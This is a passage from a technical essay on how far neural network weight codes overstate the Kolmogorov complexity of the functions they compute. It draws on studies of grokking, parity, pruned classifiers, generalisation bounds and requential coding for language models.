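For example, let P have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, let Q have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25, and let the grid of precise values have a spacing of 1/1024. Sending a value takes 11.55 bits on average, and the receiver gets 10.05 random bits back, so the net length is 1.5 bits. A finer grid raises the first two numbers equally, so the net length stays the same. It equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. As in the code of Shaw and colleagues, a weight that doesn't matter can keep the prior distribution and add no bits to the net length. Hinton and van Camp note that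 random initial weights also have a net length of 0 bits under this scheme.

Different draws from Q give slightly different networks, so the 1.5 bits describe a distribution over networks whose average error is low. The net code length therefore doesn't bound K(f) for one particular function. The argument is exact when every draw computes the same function.

He and colleagues used bits-back coding for the rotations in pruned transformers. *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* uses a similar case to show why the method is useful. Ideally, each class of equivalent matrices would have one codeword, but it is easier to encode a randomly rotated matrix and recover the bits used to choose the rotation. To recover the rotation, the decoder needs a standard orientation, which He and colleagues define using the matrix's eigenvectors. For Llama-2-7B, pruning a fifth of the dimensions reduced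 the file to 90.6% of its original size, and bits-back coding reduced it to 85.9%. Across five models, the additional saving was 3–5%. It was below 10% mainly because the large tables that convert between tokens and vectors have no rotation to exploit.

The method rounds the rotated weights, so it isn't quite lossless. Llama-2-7B's perplexity rose from 6.86 to 6.98. Jiajun He and colleagues limit the error by listing the weights with the largest errors and their correct values, which takes few bits because such weights are rare.

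### Measuring the freedom by volume

For real-valued weights, a volume replaces the count N_f, as in Bushnaq's measure of complexity. Here the volume is the share of weight space in which the network performs almost as well as at w, and specifying a smaller region takes more bits. The minimum description length principle is to choose the model that gives the shortest total code for itself and the data, and its classical theory assumes that different weights always give different predictions. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) use the volume to extend the principle to networks in which different weights can give the same function.

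Consider two weights a and b between −1 and 1, and ask what share of the square gives a loss of at most ε = 10⁻⁶:

- If the loss is a² + b², both weights must be close to 0. The region is a small disc, and pointing to it takes 20.3 bits.
- If the loss is a², then b is free. The region is a thin strip, which takes 10.0 bits.
- If the loss is (ab)², only the product has to be small. The region is a cross, which takes 7.0 bits.

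The last case is a simple form of the dead unit, with incoming weight a and outgoing weight b. If either weight is zero, the other can take any value without changing the function.

As ε shrinks, the volume of such a region scales as ε^λ times a power of log(1/ε). The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient in singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models of this kind. λ is 1 for the disc and 1/2 for the strip and the cross. For a model with d weights and no freedom, λ is d/2, and any freedom makes it smaller.

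Urdshals and colleagues prove that there is a two-part code for n random examples whose length exceeds the ideal by

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

plus a bounded term, where m is a whole number that counts effects like the widening at the centre of the cross. The ideal here is a code built by someone who knows the true distribution of the data, and the theorem assumes that some weight setting reproduces this distribution exactly. The code gives short codewords to functions that fill a large volume and refines its tolerance ε in proportion to 1/n, since n examples can't justify a finer distinction. With no freedom, the leading term would be (d/2) log n. So (d/2 − λ) log n is roughly the price of storing every weight as though it mattered.

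A less formal argument links λ to rounding. Suppose we round the weights to a grid whose cells must have no more volume than the region of weight space where the extra loss is below ε. Each weight then needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits, so networks with a larger λ should tolerate less rounding.

To test this, Urdshals and colleagues used Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, which have public snapshots from throughout training. They rounded all the weights to a fixed number of levels and looked for the smallest number that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. They estimated λ separately, by making small random moves around the trained weights and measuring how much the loss increased. Over long stretches of training, the required number of levels rose linearly with the estimated λ, with an R² of at least 0.98, though the fits leave out some snapshots. The pattern was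 weaker when they replaced matrices by products of thinner ones, and it levelled off for the largest model. The results of pruning attention heads were too irregular to compare.

Both quantities mostly grow during training, so some correlation between them is unsurprising. The estimates of λ are also only in the hundreds. Taken literally, the formula would let us store a model with billions of weights in a few hundred bits at a loss increase of 0.5, which isn't credible. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives unrealistic values for large networks and is sensitive to its settings. Their results support the claim that λ tracks compressibility within one model during training, but they don't show how many bits of slack there are.

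*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the volume more directly, as the probability that random weights give a network that behaves like a given one. The estimate fell during training and was smaller for networks that overfit than for networks that generalised. The number of bits needed to specify the region therefore grew during training and was larger for networks that had memorised their data.

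These volumes depend on average behaviour over some data, whereas Bushnaq's stricter version requires a close match on every possible input. Fewer weight settings meet this requirement, so the description of the function is longer and the slack is smaller.

### When the outputs determine the weights

When the function must be matched exactly, it can determine the weights almost completely. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves this for layered ReLU networks with real weights and inputs. Every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has a region of weight space where the exact function determines the weights up to reordering and rescaling. For a network in this region, log₂ N_f contains little more than the table's entries for order and rescaling.

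"Most" in their title refers to architectures, and some weight settings of the same architectures have much more freedom. For example, a unit in the second hidden layer receives only inputs that are zero or positive. If its weights and bias are all negative, it always outputs 0, and small changes to them have no effect. If the signs are random, the chance of this is 1 in 8 for a unit with two inputs and 1 in 2⁵¹³ for a unit with 512. We could delete such a unit, but Grillo and Montúfar also construct networks that have freedom beyond reordering and rescaling even though we can't delete any of their units.

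Cryptographers have turned this into an attack that recovers a network's weights by querying it. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and an attacker can work out the weights of individual units from the places where its slope changes. The attack in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) needs only the final label for each query. It was tested on networks with 4 or 6 hidden layers of 16 units each, trained on MNIST or a similar set of clothing images. It recovered every unit except dead and almost dead ones, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs.

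So even decisions can carry most of the information in the weights, provided that we can query any real-valued input and the network computes with high precision. But they don't reveal whether the same linear function has been added to the scores of all classes, or whether all scores have been multiplied by the same positive number, because neither change affects any label. They also don't reveal dead units. Even with access to gradients and internal activations, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, recovered none of the ReLU units in the deepest hidden layer of their largest artificial network. With Leaky ReLU, which lets through a small signal for negative inputs, they recovered 51 to 57. They also explain why two networks can make the same predictions with different weights.

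On a finite set of inputs, more weight settings make the right decisions than give the exact outputs. For XOR with the threshold at 1/2, 44 of the 262,144 settings make the right decisions, and 20 give the exact outputs. K(w) doesn't depend on whether we define the function by its decisions or by its exact outputs, so for a typical w, the looser definition moves bits from K(f) to log₂ N_f. The classifier from the first section that always answers "cat" is an extreme case, because nearly all the bits in its weights are slack when only its decisions matter.

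## How loose is the bound when the function is known?

When we know a short program for a function f, we can estimate the slack of a weight code, its length minus K(f), quite closely. The program's length is an upper bound on K(f), so the slack is at least the code length minus the program's length, and at most the code length. Programs for arithmetic, parity and small artificial languages take a few hundred bits, so if a weight code for one of these functions takes 100,000 bits, nearly all of them are slack.

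The excess can have three sources. The weights may follow a pattern that the code can't exploit. The optimiser may have stopped at weights with a long description, although the same architecture could compute the function using weights with a shorter one. Or the network may have learned a more complicated function than the intended one, in which case part of the excess is that function's extra complexity rather than slack in the bound.

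### Learning to add modulo 113

Addition modulo 113 means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. A table of the answers has 113² = 12,769 entries, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a single operation generates them all.

*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* trains small transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. Each example has five tokens: a number, the operation, another number, an equals sign and the answer. The training data covers 20% of all pairs for addition and multiplication, and 30% for subtraction and division. The network for addition has one layer, with 128 numbers at each position, four attention heads and an MLP of 512 units. Its matrices have about 226,000 entries, which take 7.2 million bits at 32 bits each.

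Such networks often switch late from memorising to generalising, which is known as grokking. In the Oxford group's example, the network answered all its training pairs correctly after a few hundred steps but failed on unseen pairs until about step 100,000. Without weight decay or other regularisation, the networks never generalised.

### Compressing the trained network

The group compressed each network in four steps:

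1. Replace each weight matrix with a product of thinner ones. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns of different strengths, and this step keeps the strongest patterns until they make up a chosen share τ of the total strength.
2. Round the remaining numbers to multiples of a step size Δ.
3. Run the changed network and accept it only if its loss has changed by less than ε.
4. Compress the accepted numbers with bzip2 and record the file size.

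An automatic search repeats these steps with different values of τ and Δ and keeps the smallest file. A 128 by 512 matrix has 65,536 entries, and each pattern needs 128 + 512 = 640 numbers, so replacing the matrix with thin ones saves space only if 102 or fewer patterns are enough. Otherwise the method leaves the matrix whole.

The resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those bzip2 produced from the unprocessed weights. Bzip2 alone saves little on noisy 32-bit numbers, so the compressed network for addition takes very roughly 180,000 to 240,000 bits. We can compare this with other descriptions of the same function, not counting the interpreter's length in any of them.

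| Description of addition modulo 113 | Bits |
|---|---|
| Trained transformer, 32 bits per weight | 7,200,000 |
| Trained transformer, compressed | 180,000–240,000 (estimate) |
| Table of all 12,769 answers | 87,086 |
| Hand-built network, 16 bits per parameter | 7,408 |
| Python: `lambda a,b:(a+b)%113` | 160 |

The compressed transformer takes two to three times as many bits as the answer table. Even if bzip2 alone halved the raw weights, the final file would still be slightly longer than the table. Any function that maps two numbers below 113 to a third has a table of this size, even one with random answers. The compressed weights therefore don't prove that the network's answers follow a rule, although the Python program shows that they do.

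### A smaller network for the same task

The hand-built network in the table takes 226 inputs, one for each possible value of each number. It computes the sum exactly, as follows:

1. One unit computes s = a + b, using the weights 0, 1, 2, ..., 112 for each number.
2. Three units compute ReLU(s), ReLU(s − 112) and ReLU(s − 113). The last two differ by 1 if s is at least 113, and by 0 otherwise.
3. One unit subtracts 113 times that difference from s. The result r is the remainder.
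4. For each possible answer c, the network outputs the score 2cr − c². This equals r² − (r − c)², so the correct answer has the highest score and leads by at least 1.

For 100 + 50, the three units hold 150, 38 and 37, so r = 150 − 113 = 37. The network has 463 parameters, all whole numbers that fit in 16 bits, so storing them takes 7,408 bits, a twelfth of the size of the answer table. Even a crude code can therefore be shorter than the table if the weights are well chosen. The parameters also follow simple rules, so a program of a few hundred bits could print them.

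This network shows that a weight code for this function can be far shorter than 180,000 bits. Its architecture differs from the transformer's, so it doesn't prove that the transformer has weight settings with equally short codes.

### What the compressed file computes

The compressed transformer may not compute addition modulo 113 at all, because the Oxford group allowed the loss to change by up to ε = 1. For example, a network that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 and one wrong answer 0.5 on every pair has a loss of −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92, which is below 1, but its top answer is always wrong. Such an extreme case is unlikely, but the criterion doesn't exclude it. The group notes that accuracy could replace the loss in step 3.

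With only 12,769 inputs, we can repair the code by adding a list of corrections, as we did for the function of 20 bits. Each correction gives a pair and its right answer, which takes 21 bits, so if the network got 1% of the pairs wrong, the list would add about 2,700 bits. That is small compared with the file.

The file size also sets a limit on the error that we can guarantee for new pairs. The group uses a bound of the form

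test error ≤ training error + √((K + 2 log K + log(1/δ)) / 2n),

where K is the complexity of the network, n is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. For addition, n is 2,554. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the bound says something only if K is below about 5,100 bits. The compressed network is about 40 times too long, and the bounds were vacuous for all the tasks and training methods. The 160-bit Python program would give a useful bound of about 19% at 99% confidence, even though it was compared with the same 2,554 examples.

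### Noise in the weights, and patterns that bzip2 misses

The Oxford group used the compressed sizes mainly to follow the networks through training. With the full method, the size rises while a network memorises its training pairs and falls when it generalises, or stays high if it never does. Part of this pattern depends on the compression method. When the group applied bzip2 directly to the weights, the file size hardly changed during training. When they rounded the weights but left out the low-rank step, the files were about twice as long, and the size no longer fell for addition and subtraction under ordinary weight decay.

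The training method also affects how loose the bound is. The group added random noise to the weights at every step, so that the network couldn't rely on details finer than the noise, and penalised matrices that needed many patterns. Of the methods they compared, this one gave the shortest total code for the weights and the data. Weight decay alone doesn't prevent a network from storing information in the low-order digits of its weights.

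A better code would have to use how these networks add. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* describes the algorithm a one-layer transformer learns. The network turns the inputs a and b into rotations, combines them, and scores each possible answer c based on cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is a multiple of 2π/113. The cosine is largest when c is the correct answer.

The weights that encode a number are therefore approximately waves. Suppose a column of 113 weights is a pure cosine wave. At 16 bits each, the weights take 1,808 bits, but a code designed for waves needs only 38: 6 for one of the 56 possible frequencies, and 16 each for the height and the starting point. bzip2 compresses repeated sequences of bytes, so it can't exploit this pattern. The low-rank step captures some of it, because every wave of a given frequency is a combination of one sine and one cosine.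 If a network used five frequencies, ten patterns would be enough for its whole table of numbers. But the file would still list the 113 values of each pattern, with their noise.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) builds networks for addition modulo 97 directly from waves. These networks have no biases, because the biases in the trained networks were close to zero. With ReLU units, square-wave input weights gave higher accuracy than sine-wave ones. A square wave has only two values, so even a code that lists each input weight separately needs only one bit per weight.

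### The same features with different compressibility

Networks that learn the same algorithm can differ in how far we can compress them. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) trained networks with one hidden layer to add modulo 113, using 70% of the input pairs. They multiplied the initial weights by a factor w₀. The networks generalised late when w₀ was above about 0.4 and learned steadily when it was lower. In both cases, the hidden units specialised in single frequencies to a similar degree.

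Manning-Coe and colleagues measured compressibility by pruning. They set a growing share of the smallest weights in each layer to zero and averaged the test accuracy over all shares. If the average is a, the compressibility is 1/(1 − a). For example, a network that keeps 100% accuracy until 80% of its weights are gone and then drops to zero accuracy has a compressibility of 5.

Lowering w₀ made the networks that learned steadily more compressible, but w₀ made no significant difference to those that grokked. When lower w₀ was combined with stronger weight decay, the best networks were about five times as compressible as the grokked ones. In the extreme case, Manning-Coe and colleagues removed 95% of the weights and lost 5% in accuracy. A code that records which weights remain and stores each of them in 16 bits would take about 1.1 bits per original weight, one fifteenth of the full size. However,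 the units in this case were no longer tuned to clear frequencies, so the features had changed too.

Away from that extreme, the networks had learned the same features, so most of the difference in compressibility comes from the optimiser. The gain in compressibility disappeared when the batch size rose from 64 to 200, and it did not appear in a second task, classifying snapshots of a simple magnet. Compressibility was also unrelated to the learning coefficient λ, unlike in the language models of the last section.

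### Parity: a short code that training misses

Shaw and colleagues tested whether training finds the short codes they had proved to exist. They trained a 42-layer transformer on 100,000 strings of 1 to 20 bits, each labelled with its parity, and tested it on strings of 21 to 40 bits. They trained it to minimize the total code length of the weights and the labels, using their flexible code, which gives each weight its own probability distribution.

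They also set the weights by hand, using a compiler that translates small programs into transformer weights. The program moves through the string one position per layer and flips a stored bit at each 1. All the networks in the table classify every training string correctly.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Weight code | Labels | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Labels only | – | 25 bits | 56.4% |
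| Random | Weight code and labels | 2.8 million bits | 236 bits | 60.4% |
| Hand-set | Weight code and labels | 870 bits | 0 bits | 100% |

The trained network takes 2.8 million bits because the optimiser failed to find the hand-set weights. The code and the architecture aren't the cause, since they allow a description of 870 bits. The objective isn't either, since the hand-set weights have a far lower total. The trained network's code is 28 times longer than the roughly 100,000 bits needed to send the 100,000 labels without a model. Plain gradient descent did worse than the Adam optimiser used for the table. Its weight code was slightly shorter, at 2.4 million bits, but the labels took 158,000 bits, more than they would without a model.

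The ratio between the lengths of the two weight codes, about 3,200, doesn't measure how loose the bound is, because the networks compute different functions. They agree on the training strings, but on longer strings the trained network does little better than guessing. If its answers there follow no simple pattern, its function is much more complex than parity, and many of the 2.8 million bits may be necessary to describe it.

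A repeatable training run is a program for the final weights, so the size of its code limits how complex the network's function can be. Suppose the training script, including the code that generates the training strings, takes 30 kilobytes, or 240,000 bits. Then K(f) for the trained network is at most about 240,000 bits on a machine that already has the same software libraries, and at least 2.5 million of the 2.8 million bits are slack. The network's function could still be hundreds of times more complex than parity.

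### A task where the functions agree

Shaw and colleagues removed the difference in function by using a much simpler task, in which a network copies four bits. Training covers all 16 possible inputs. The network has 16 hidden units and 148 parameters.

The hand-set solution uses four hidden units, one for each bit, with weights of 20 and biases of −10. If an input bit is 1, its hidden unit outputs 20 − 10 = 10, and the output score is 20 · 10 − 10 = 190, which gives a probability of almost exactly 1. If the bit is 0, the hidden unit outputs 0 and the score is −10, which gives a probability close to 0.

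This solution has a total code length of 99 bits. Starting from random weights, the best training run that copied every bit correctly reached 337 bits, with 224 for the weights and 112 for the labels. Both networks have the same decisions, architecture and coding scheme, so the optimiser is responsible for the factor of 3.4. Even the 99-bit code is longer than the truth table, which has 16 · 4 = 64 bits.

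When Shaw and colleagues gave the weight code more influence during training, the code shrank to 3 bits because the network learned almost nothing, and accuracy fell to 54%.

They then compared the distributions used to code the two networks' weights. In the hand-set solution, the shared prior has narrow peaks at the few values the weights take. In the trained network, the prior had collapsed into a single broad peak, so encoding each weight's exact position took extra bits. They suggest that this collapse is one reason training fails, and that other optimisers or codes might avoid it.

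### Training that moves away from a short code

Training can also lengthen the code of a network that already works. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) trained small recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and predict the next symbol. For each language, they started from a network that already matched the true probabilities, either built by hand or taken from an earlier search. One language, aⁿbⁿ, consists of strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. Another, Dyck-1, consists of strings of correctly matched brackets.

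Their weight code stores each weight as a fraction, with a sign, a numerator and a denominator. The weight 0.1 takes few bits because it equals 1/10, while 0.02234 takes more because it equals 1117/50,000. The code also describes the units and their connections. Under this code, the network for aⁿbⁿ takes 139 bits. A Python expression that gives the same probabilities takes about 100 characters, or 800 bits. So, as with XOR, only comparisons under the same code are informative.

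Abudy and colleagues then trained the correct networks further by gradient descent. They used versions with smooth activations and counted only the bits in the weights. The table gives the results without regularisation.

| Language | Code length before | Code length after | Test loss above the optimum, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 274 bits | 5,524 bits | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 599 bits | 20,043 bits | 0.0% | 0.1% |
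| Dyck-1 | 148 bits | 4,876 bits | 0.8% | 1.0% |

For aⁿbⁿ, training lengthened the code for the weights by 5,250 bits and shortened the code for the training data by less than 3 bits. The sum of the absolute weights rose by 1.8%, so the weights probably moved very little. Under a fraction code, a small change to a weight can add many bits. With a sign bit and the Elias delta code from earlier, a weight of 1 takes 3 bits as 1/1, while 1.0001 takes 41 bits as 10,001/10,000.

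Training changed the network's probabilities, and describing the new ones exactly may take thousands of bits. But if we accept any function with nearly the same loss, the original 274-bit weights are good enough and almost all the new bits are slack. The increase also depends on the code, and would be zero in a plain 32-bit format, where the weights take the same space before and after training.

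The common penalties on the absolute values or squares of the weights didn't help. They gave code lengths within about 6% of those in the table and test losses up to 5% above the optimum.

### Is the optimiser or the objective at fault?

Abudy and colleagues blame the objective, because ordinary training does not reward keeping the weights simple. To test this, they replaced gradient descent with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the better ones. When the objective included the code length, the search kept the 139-bit network for aⁿbⁿ. With an unregularised objective, the code grew to 385 bits even though only the weights could change.

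In the parity experiment, by contrast, the objective rewarded short codes and training still didn't find them. The two results are compatible because Abudy and colleagues started from correct networks. They showed that a search with a good objective keeps a short solution it already has, but finding one from a random start is harder. They report that an earlier search of this kind found perfect networks for several languages but failed on Dyck-2, which has two kinds of brackets. Their code length also isn't differentiable, so it can't be minimized by gradient descent. Their genetic algorithm runs used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours.

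The hand-built networks could also be shortened. For a language of nested sums such as ((1+1)+(1+1)), the search shortened the description from 967 to 635 bits by changing only the weights, with the same loss on the training and test data. When it could also change the units and connections, it reached 431 bits. For Dyck-2, the search shortened the description from 579 to 327 bits, but the training data then took 9 more bits to encode and the test loss rose to 2% above the optimum. That network is shorter partly because it computes a slightly different function.

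## How loose is the bound for image classifiers and language models?

Nobody knows a short program that recognises dogs in photographs or continues an English sentence, so we can't estimate the slack for such a network by comparing its weight code with a program, as we did for parity. But every weight code gives an upper bound on K(f). If the network has memorised random data, we also get a lower bound, because those random bits can be recovered from its function.

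Many of the shortest known weight codes for realistic networks come from research on generalisation, which is how well a network performs on unseen data. Researchers compress networks as much as they can because a short code limits the error on such data.

### How a code length limits the error on new data

Suppose we choose a classifier and then measure its error rate on n random examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Training instead uses the examples to choose the classifier, so it may select one that merely happens to fit them.

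We can deal with this by allotting each classifier h a failure probability of δ · 2^(−K(h)) in advance. By Kraft's inequality these probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the guarantee holds for every classifier at once, including the one that training picks. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δ · 2^(−K(h)) gives the penalty ε for each classifier.

In practice we have a code of L bits rather than K(h) itself. With the simple end marker, K(h) is at most about L + 2 log₂ L, given the decoder. This gives a slightly tighter form of the bound that we applied to modular addition:

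error on new data ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + 2 ln L + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

Lotfi and colleagues use this argument with a tighter but more complicated formula. In both versions the penalty grows with the number of bits, so an upper bound on K(h) is enough for a valid guarantee, even though K is uncomputable.

With 50,000 training images and a code of 10,000 bits, the penalty is about 26 percentage points. A code a quarter as long would halve it. The penalty reaches 100 points at about 2.9 bits per training example, and beyond that the guarantee is vacuous. The compressed transformers for modular arithmetic were far over this limit.

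The formula can't be used in reverse, so a low test error is no evidence that K(f) is small. If we add a table of a million random bits to a good classifier, and the classifier uses the table only for images nobody will ever show it, K(f) rises by about a million bits while the error on new data stays the same.

### Pruned image classifiers

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* gave the first guarantee of this kind for a realistic image classifier. The researchers started with LeNet-5, a network with 431,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST. At 32 bits each, the weights take 13.8 million bits. The researchers set all but 1.5% of the weights to zero, rounded the remaining weights to 16 values per layer, and stored their positions with an arithmetic coder.

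The resulting code takes 8.1 KiB, or about 66,000 bits. The values of the roughly 6,500 surviving weights account for only 26,000 of these, so most of the code records which weights survived.

The team then reduced the size further with an argument like bits-back coding, since the network works almost as well with a little random noise added to its weights. The resulting "effective size" of 51,000 bits guarantees an error rate below 46%. As with Hinton and van Camp's method, the reduced figure doesn't bound K(f) for one particular network, so the upper bound is still about 66,000 bits.

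ImageNet is much harder, with 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The team pruned 67% of the weights of MobileNet, a network designed to be small, and compressed the network from 49.7 million bits to 3.7 million. The resulting bound guaranteed an error rate of at most 96.5%. Random guessing is wrong 99.9% of the time, so the guarantee is only just informative.

### Training in a random subspace

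Lotfi and colleagues avoided the cost of recording positions. They wrote the D weights of a network as

θ = θ₀ + Pw,

where θ₀ is the list of random initial weights, P is a random matrix, and w is a list of only d numbers, with d far smaller than D. Training changes w and nothing else. A pseudo-random generator produces θ₀ and P, so the decoder can rebuild both from a seed, and the code only has to store w. This removes a source of slack from an earlier section, the initial noise that an ordinary entropy coder has to store in full.

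For MNIST, 1,000 numbers with seven possible values each were enough. If we itemise the bits as we did for entropy codes, these numbers take at most about 3,000 bits. The reported size is 0.38 KB, or about 3,100 bits. The next table compares this method with pruning, rounding and entropy coding on five image datasets. Lotfi and colleagues ran both methods, and the percentages are upper bounds on the error rate that hold with 95% confidence.

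| Images | Pruned code | Guaranteed error | Subspace code | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 53,000 bits | 47.9% | 3,100 bits | 11.6% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 29,000 bits | 54.9% | 6,600 bits | 32.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 35,000 bits | 74.4% | 11,000 bits | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 470,000 bits | 100.0% | 9,800 bits | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 420,000 bits | 99.9% | 34,000 bits | 94.6% |

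The CIFAR-10 code is short enough to compress the training labels. The 50,000 labels take 166,000 bits without a model. Lotfi and colleagues needed as little as 8.6 KB, or about 70,000 bits, to encode both a network and the labels using its predictions.

On ImageNet the subspace method reduced the code to 46.3 KB, about 380,000 bits, a tenth the size of the pruned MobileNet's code. Part of the saving comes from describing a worse classifier. By the formula above, 380,000 bits and 1.2 million images give a penalty of about 33 points. The bound guaranteed an error of at most 93.5%, so the compressed network must have misclassified at least 60% of its training images, while the MobileNet misclassified 35%.

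The sizes also depend on how good the compression method is. When Lotfi and colleagues widened their networks, the total code length rose slowly, although wider networks tend to generalise better. They thought their codes were unlikely to be close to the theoretical limit.

### Guarantees that move the bits elsewhere

Lotfi and colleagues report a much better guarantee for ImageNet, an error below 40.9%, but it puts no useful limit on K(f). They trained a network on half of the images and gave it to the decoder, then used the other half to adjust it and counted only the code length of the adjustment. The best result came from making no adjustment, so the code was practically empty and the guarantee amounted to an ordinary test on held-out images. The decoder here is the interpreter that already contains the trained weights, from the derivation of the one-way bound.

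A guarantee on a compressed network's error can also give one for the original network. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) uses the fact that a network f can only be wrong on inputs where a simpler network h is wrong or where f and h disagree. The error of f is therefore at most the error of h plus the rate at which they disagree, which we can estimate from unlabeled images. If h errs on at most 12% of inputs and the two disagree on at most 3%, f errs on at most 15%. The paper applies this to image classifiers and to language models that judge whether product reviews are positive. But as we saw earlier, agreement on most inputs is not enough to bound K(f).

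### Coding a language model through its training

Methods that store rounded weights need at least about one bit per weight, so the code length grows in proportion to the size of the network even if training has hardly changed the weights. For example, a short program can reproduce a billion-weight network trained on three sentences by rerunning its training, but you can't find that program by rounding the final weights.

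In prequential coding, an older method, the sender and the receiver start with identical networks. The sender encodes the first batch of text using the network's predictions, both sides train on that batch, and they continue with the next one. The receiver ends up with the trained network and all of the training text, which is wasteful if we only want the network. A common rule for training a language model efficiently is to use 20 tokens of text per parameter. Even at 2 bits per token, the text would take 40 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits of an uncompressed weight.

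Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, noticed that the receiver doesn't need these particular batches. Any other batch with the same statistics would train an equally good network. Their code describes a student network with the help of a teacher, a second network that only the sender has and that trains on real text:

1. Both sides hold the same student and the same pseudo-random generator.
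2. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches, which is the same list on both sides.
3. The sender uses the teacher to accept one candidate, by a rule that makes the accepted batch look like a random sample from the teacher.
4. The sender transmits the number of that candidate.
5. Both sides regenerate the batch, train the student on it, and return to step 2.

The length of each message is close to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student, which is small when their predictions are similar. For example, suppose a batch is 1,000 coin tosses, and the student gives heads a probability of 0.6 while the teacher gives it 0.7. Encoding a batch from the teacher with the student's predictions takes about 912 bits. The divergence is only 31 bits, and the message takes at most about 46 bits on average, including the bits that mark where the number ends. If the student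 agreed with the teacher, the sender could accept the first candidate every time.

The receiver reconstructs the student's weights exactly, without access to the teacher or the real text. The messages and the training code together form a program for the student's function, so their total length is an upper bound on K(f) for the student, up to a constant. Decoding takes a whole training run, which is allowed because K ignores running time.

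### How short are these codes?

Qiu and colleagues compared the methods on transformers with 100 million parameters, each trained on 2 billion tokens of text or images. Per token, their code was 10 to 100 times shorter than the prequential code, which was longer than the uncompressed 32-bit weights. For language models trained with 20 tokens per parameter, their code takes about 1 bit per parameter, and less as the models grow.

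They turned the code lengths into guarantees with a version of the bound made for predicting tokens:

loss on new text ≤ training loss + C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C.

Here V is the number of different tokens, Σ is a non-negative term that depends on how much the loss varies, and C is essentially the code length in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits) divided by the number of training tokens. The guarantee applies to slightly smoothed predictions.

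The largest of the models trained on single characters of web text has 247 million parameters, and its guaranteed loss on new text is within 0.26 nats per character of its training loss. Guessing uniformly among the 96 different characters would give a loss of 4.56 nats.

This gap limits how long the code can be. Since Σ can't be negative, C ln 96 + √(2C) is at most 0.26, so C is at most 0.017. With 20 characters per parameter, the code can use just under half a bit per parameter, or about 120 million bits for the whole model. If we could round the same weights to 4 bits each without any loss, C would be 0.14 and the gap at least 1.16 nats.

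Larger models also needed shorter codes for the same performance. Qiu and colleagues measured how many bits each model needed to reach a fixed loss. The number fell as the parameter count grew about a hundredfold, and also when they averaged the predictions of up to eight networks. Lotfi and colleagues had found the opposite trend with subspace codes. Part of the improvement comes from the decoder, which does more computation when it trains a larger network, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that a similar amount of computation might shorten the codes of small networks too.

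The code describes the student network, so its length bounds K(f) for the student's function, not the teacher's. The student's loss on real text stays close to the teacher's, but the two networks compute different functions.

Second, no one has stored a large model this way. To send a message of 31 bits, the sender must search through about 2³¹, or 2 billion, candidates, and each extra bit doubles the search. Qiu and colleagues instead drew the batches directly from the teacher and added up the divergences. The resulting students have the same statistics as those the real procedure would produce, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the actual code length would be close to the sum. Their work shows that such short codes exist for students of this kind.

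Finally, the code records everything the student learned during training, including what it later forgot. The code length can only grow as training continues, so the true K(f) may be much lower.

### Small updates to a large model

Several guarantees from 2026 count only the bits needed to encode a small change to a base language model, and the decoder is given the base model. They therefore bound the conditional complexity K(f | A), where A contains the base model, rather than K(f).

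Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied models that learn by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and programming exercises. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters, and trained a teacher version with many adjustable weights. They then trained a student to imitate the teacher. The student had only 16 adjustable numbers for each weight matrix it changed, and they rounded those numbers to five levels.

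This order works because the guarantee depends on the final code, not on the search that found it, so the teacher can use any number of bits. Training the small student directly by trial and error gave guarantees that were 15% worse on average.

The model's answers are partly random, so Zhu and colleagues treat the random numbers used to generate an answer as an extra input. With those numbers fixed, the model is a deterministic function and the usual argument applies.

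In four domains, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's. The training sets for mathematics, programming and general knowledge each had about 440,000 to 500,000 tasks, and the penalty for the code length was 7 to 8 points. A penalty of that size corresponds to a code of a few thousand bits by the formula at the start of this section.

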